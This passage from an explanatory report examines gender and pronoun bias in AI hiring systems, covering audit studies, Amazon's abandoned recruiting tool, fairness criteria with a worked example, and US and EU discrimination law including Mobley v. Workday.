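They report that the edit kept bias below 2.5% in all cases, but this is true only of the averages across instructions. With one instruction, the edit widened Gemma-3 12B's gap in favour of women from 3.6 to 5.4 points. With another, it nearly closed the gap but also raised acceptance rates for both groups, from 47.7% to 72.1% for men and from 51.4% to 72.5% for women. This model also lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test, while the other three lost between 0.1 and 1.1.

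### Human employers and stated pronouns

Human employers don't show the same average preference for women. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. On average, reply rates did not differ significantly between men and women, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

The closest human counterpart to Rozado's pronoun test is *Taryn versus Taryn (she/her) versus Taryn (they/them)* (Eames, 2024). Eames sent employers thousands of invented résumés in pairs. Only one résumé in each pair listed pronouns below the name. Listing "they/them" lowered the rate of positive replies by 5.4 percentage points, and the penalty was about twice as large in Republican areas as in Democratic ones. The results for "he/him" and "she/her" were inconclusive.

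Language models slightly favored candidates who stated "he/him" or "she/her", but the evidence on human employers is too weak to show whether they do the same. None of the model audits described here included "they/them", the only pronouns for which Eames found a clear penalty, so a model could treat applicants who state them better or worse than human employers do.

### Amazon's tool and systems in use

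The best-known biased hiring system is one that Amazon abandoned. Jeffrey Dastin reported on it for Reuters in October 2018, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with the project. A team began building the software in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. It trained the models on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

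By 2015, Amazon had realised that its hiring system wasn't rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The system marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but couldn't be sure that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017.

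The Reuters report on Amazon's hiring tool doesn't establish that a biased system rejected women, though the case is often cited as proof. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but didn't rely on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters gave no error rates. The reported signals were proxies for gender rather than pronouns, which fits the finding that scrubbing biographies leaves other evidence of gender in the text.

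Outsiders know little about the systems that employers use today. More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, a large supplier of hiring software. The company describes three of its features in court filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches an opening, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two firms built them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

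An audit of GPT-4o with a researcher's prompt can't show how a hiring product behaves, because that depends on which model the product contains, whether names and pronouns reach that model, and how often recruiters follow its suggestions. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. These audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups or gives them high scores. They can reveal unequal results, but not whether a pronoun caused them.

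### Hiding gender, equalising results or using gender as a correction

When the applications in an audit differ only in gender cues, those cues cause any systematic difference in the model's results for men and women. Real applicants also differ in their careers, and people disagree about how a fair model should treat those differences.

One proposal is to hide gender from the model so that it can't use a person's sex against them. This may take more than removing names, because real CVs contain other signs of gender. Rozado's results seem to support the proposal, since the preference for women vanished when neutral labels replaced the names, but those CVs were designed to contain no other signs of gender.

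Others judge a model by its results. They may want equal selection rates for men and women, or equality of opportunity, which means that qualified people in each group have the same chance of selection. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the second criterion.

A third position is that a model should be given gender as an input if this makes its assessments of people more accurate. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that leaving race out of an algorithm's inputs can make admissions both less accurate and less fair, and the same argument applies to gender. In their view, a developer should first make the best possible prediction and then decide how to use it, with different thresholds for different groups if necessary.

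Suppose 160 men and 160 women apply for a job, and 100 of each are qualified. Men who have had a career break are less likely to be qualified than other men, since 10 of the 100 qualified men and 30 of the 60 unqualified men have had one. Among women, a break is unrelated to being qualified, since 40 of the 100 qualified women and 24 of the 60 unqualified women have had one. The model invites anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified.

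Only 50 of the 104 people with a career break are qualified, so a model without access to gender rejects them all. A model with access to gender rejects only the men with a break, because 62.5% of women are qualified whether or not they have had one. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the employer instead invites women with breaks at random until the selection rates match.

| Rule | Qualified men invited | Qualified women invited | All men invited | All women invited |
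|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender hidden | 90% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Gender visible | 90% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Equal rates for qualified people | 90% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Equal rates for all applicants | 90% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Hiding gender turns a 10-point gap in favour of qualified women into a 30-point gap against them and lowers the share of correct decisions from 69% to 64%. If the model had been given gender but rejected everyone with a break anyway, hiding gender would not have changed the 30-point gap.

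The other rules have drawbacks too. The most accurate rule invites every woman, including all 60 who are unqualified, and rejects the ten qualified men who took a break. One of these men could fairly object that a woman with the same CV got an interview. The rule that equalises interview rates for qualified men and women still leaves their overall rates unequal. If the overall rates are equalised instead, there is a 15-point gap between qualified men and qualified women.

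The employer could also use gender only to check the model. The employer would then find that screening out applicants with career breaks excludes many qualified women, and could replace that criterion with a better one, such as a work sample. Nobody's gender would affect the decision on their application. This works only if a better criterion exists, and the employer would still need gender data for the check.

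### Applicants outside a he/she scheme

Each of these positions is harder to apply to people who use "they" or another pronoun, or who state none. A comparison of men and women leaves them out. Adding a third group helps only if that group is large enough. If five qualified applicants use "they", a single decision changes their selection rate by 20 percentage points.

Hiding gender can also single out applicants who use "they". If a program deletes "(she/her)" and "(he/him)" but not "(they/them)", only those applicants still have stated pronouns on their applications. The simplest remedy is to remove every pronoun statement. To test whether a model scores applicants lower for "they/them", an auditor would keep the rest of the application fixed and compare the scores with each pronoun statement and with none.

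Someone called Emily who states "he/him" would still count as a woman in an audit that guessed gender only from first names. The audits by Rozado and by Keita and colleagues always paired names with matching pronouns, so they don't show which cue a model follows when the two conflict.

### Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union

American law distinguishes between using sex directly and using a neutral criterion with unequal effects. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat an applicant worse because of sex, which lawyers call disparate treatment. An employer does this if it uses a model that rejects a person described as "she" but accepts the same person described as "he". The law also protects men from the reverse. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being transgender is also sex discrimination.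 The same reasoning may protect applicants who state "they/them", but the court didn't rule on nonbinary people.

Title VII also covers disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. If a neutral criterion disadvantages women, the employer must show that the criterion is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, an applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have reduced the disparity. Using a model that rejects people with career breaks could be unlawful on this basis, even if gender is not one of its inputs.

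As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as a sign of such effects. In the example, the rates with gender hidden are 60% and 75%, a ratio of exactly 0.8, so the model would just pass, even though it rejects 40% of the qualified women. With gender visible, it would fail because of its low selection rate for men.

Correcting the gap with separate rules for women also risks violating Title VII, which forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by sex on employment tests. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court did allow an employer to consider sex as one factor under a voluntary plan for jobs where women were badly under-represented. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but the order didn't change the statute, so applicants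 can still sue.

The European Union makes a similar distinction in Directive 2006/54 on equal treatment of men and women at work. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of sex, and employers can justify it only in narrow cases, such as a role that genuinely requires a man or a woman. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, and employers can justify it only if the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

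European law also allows some positive action. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice accepted a rule that preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented, because the rule allowed each man to be assessed individually. Software that automatically raised every woman's score would be hard to reconcile with that condition.

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high risk, which adds requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's final approval of changes to the Act in June 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new date for the high-risk rules as December 2, 2027. In the meantime, the 2006 directive applies to employers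 whether or not they use software.

In the United States, the main test case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for Northern California. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its software, and let the disparate impact claims proceed. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is based there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

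The applicants now want to sue as nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to deny that request and to break up the age collective, Bot Mutiny reports. The company argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives March 9, 2027 as the collective's hearing date. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.
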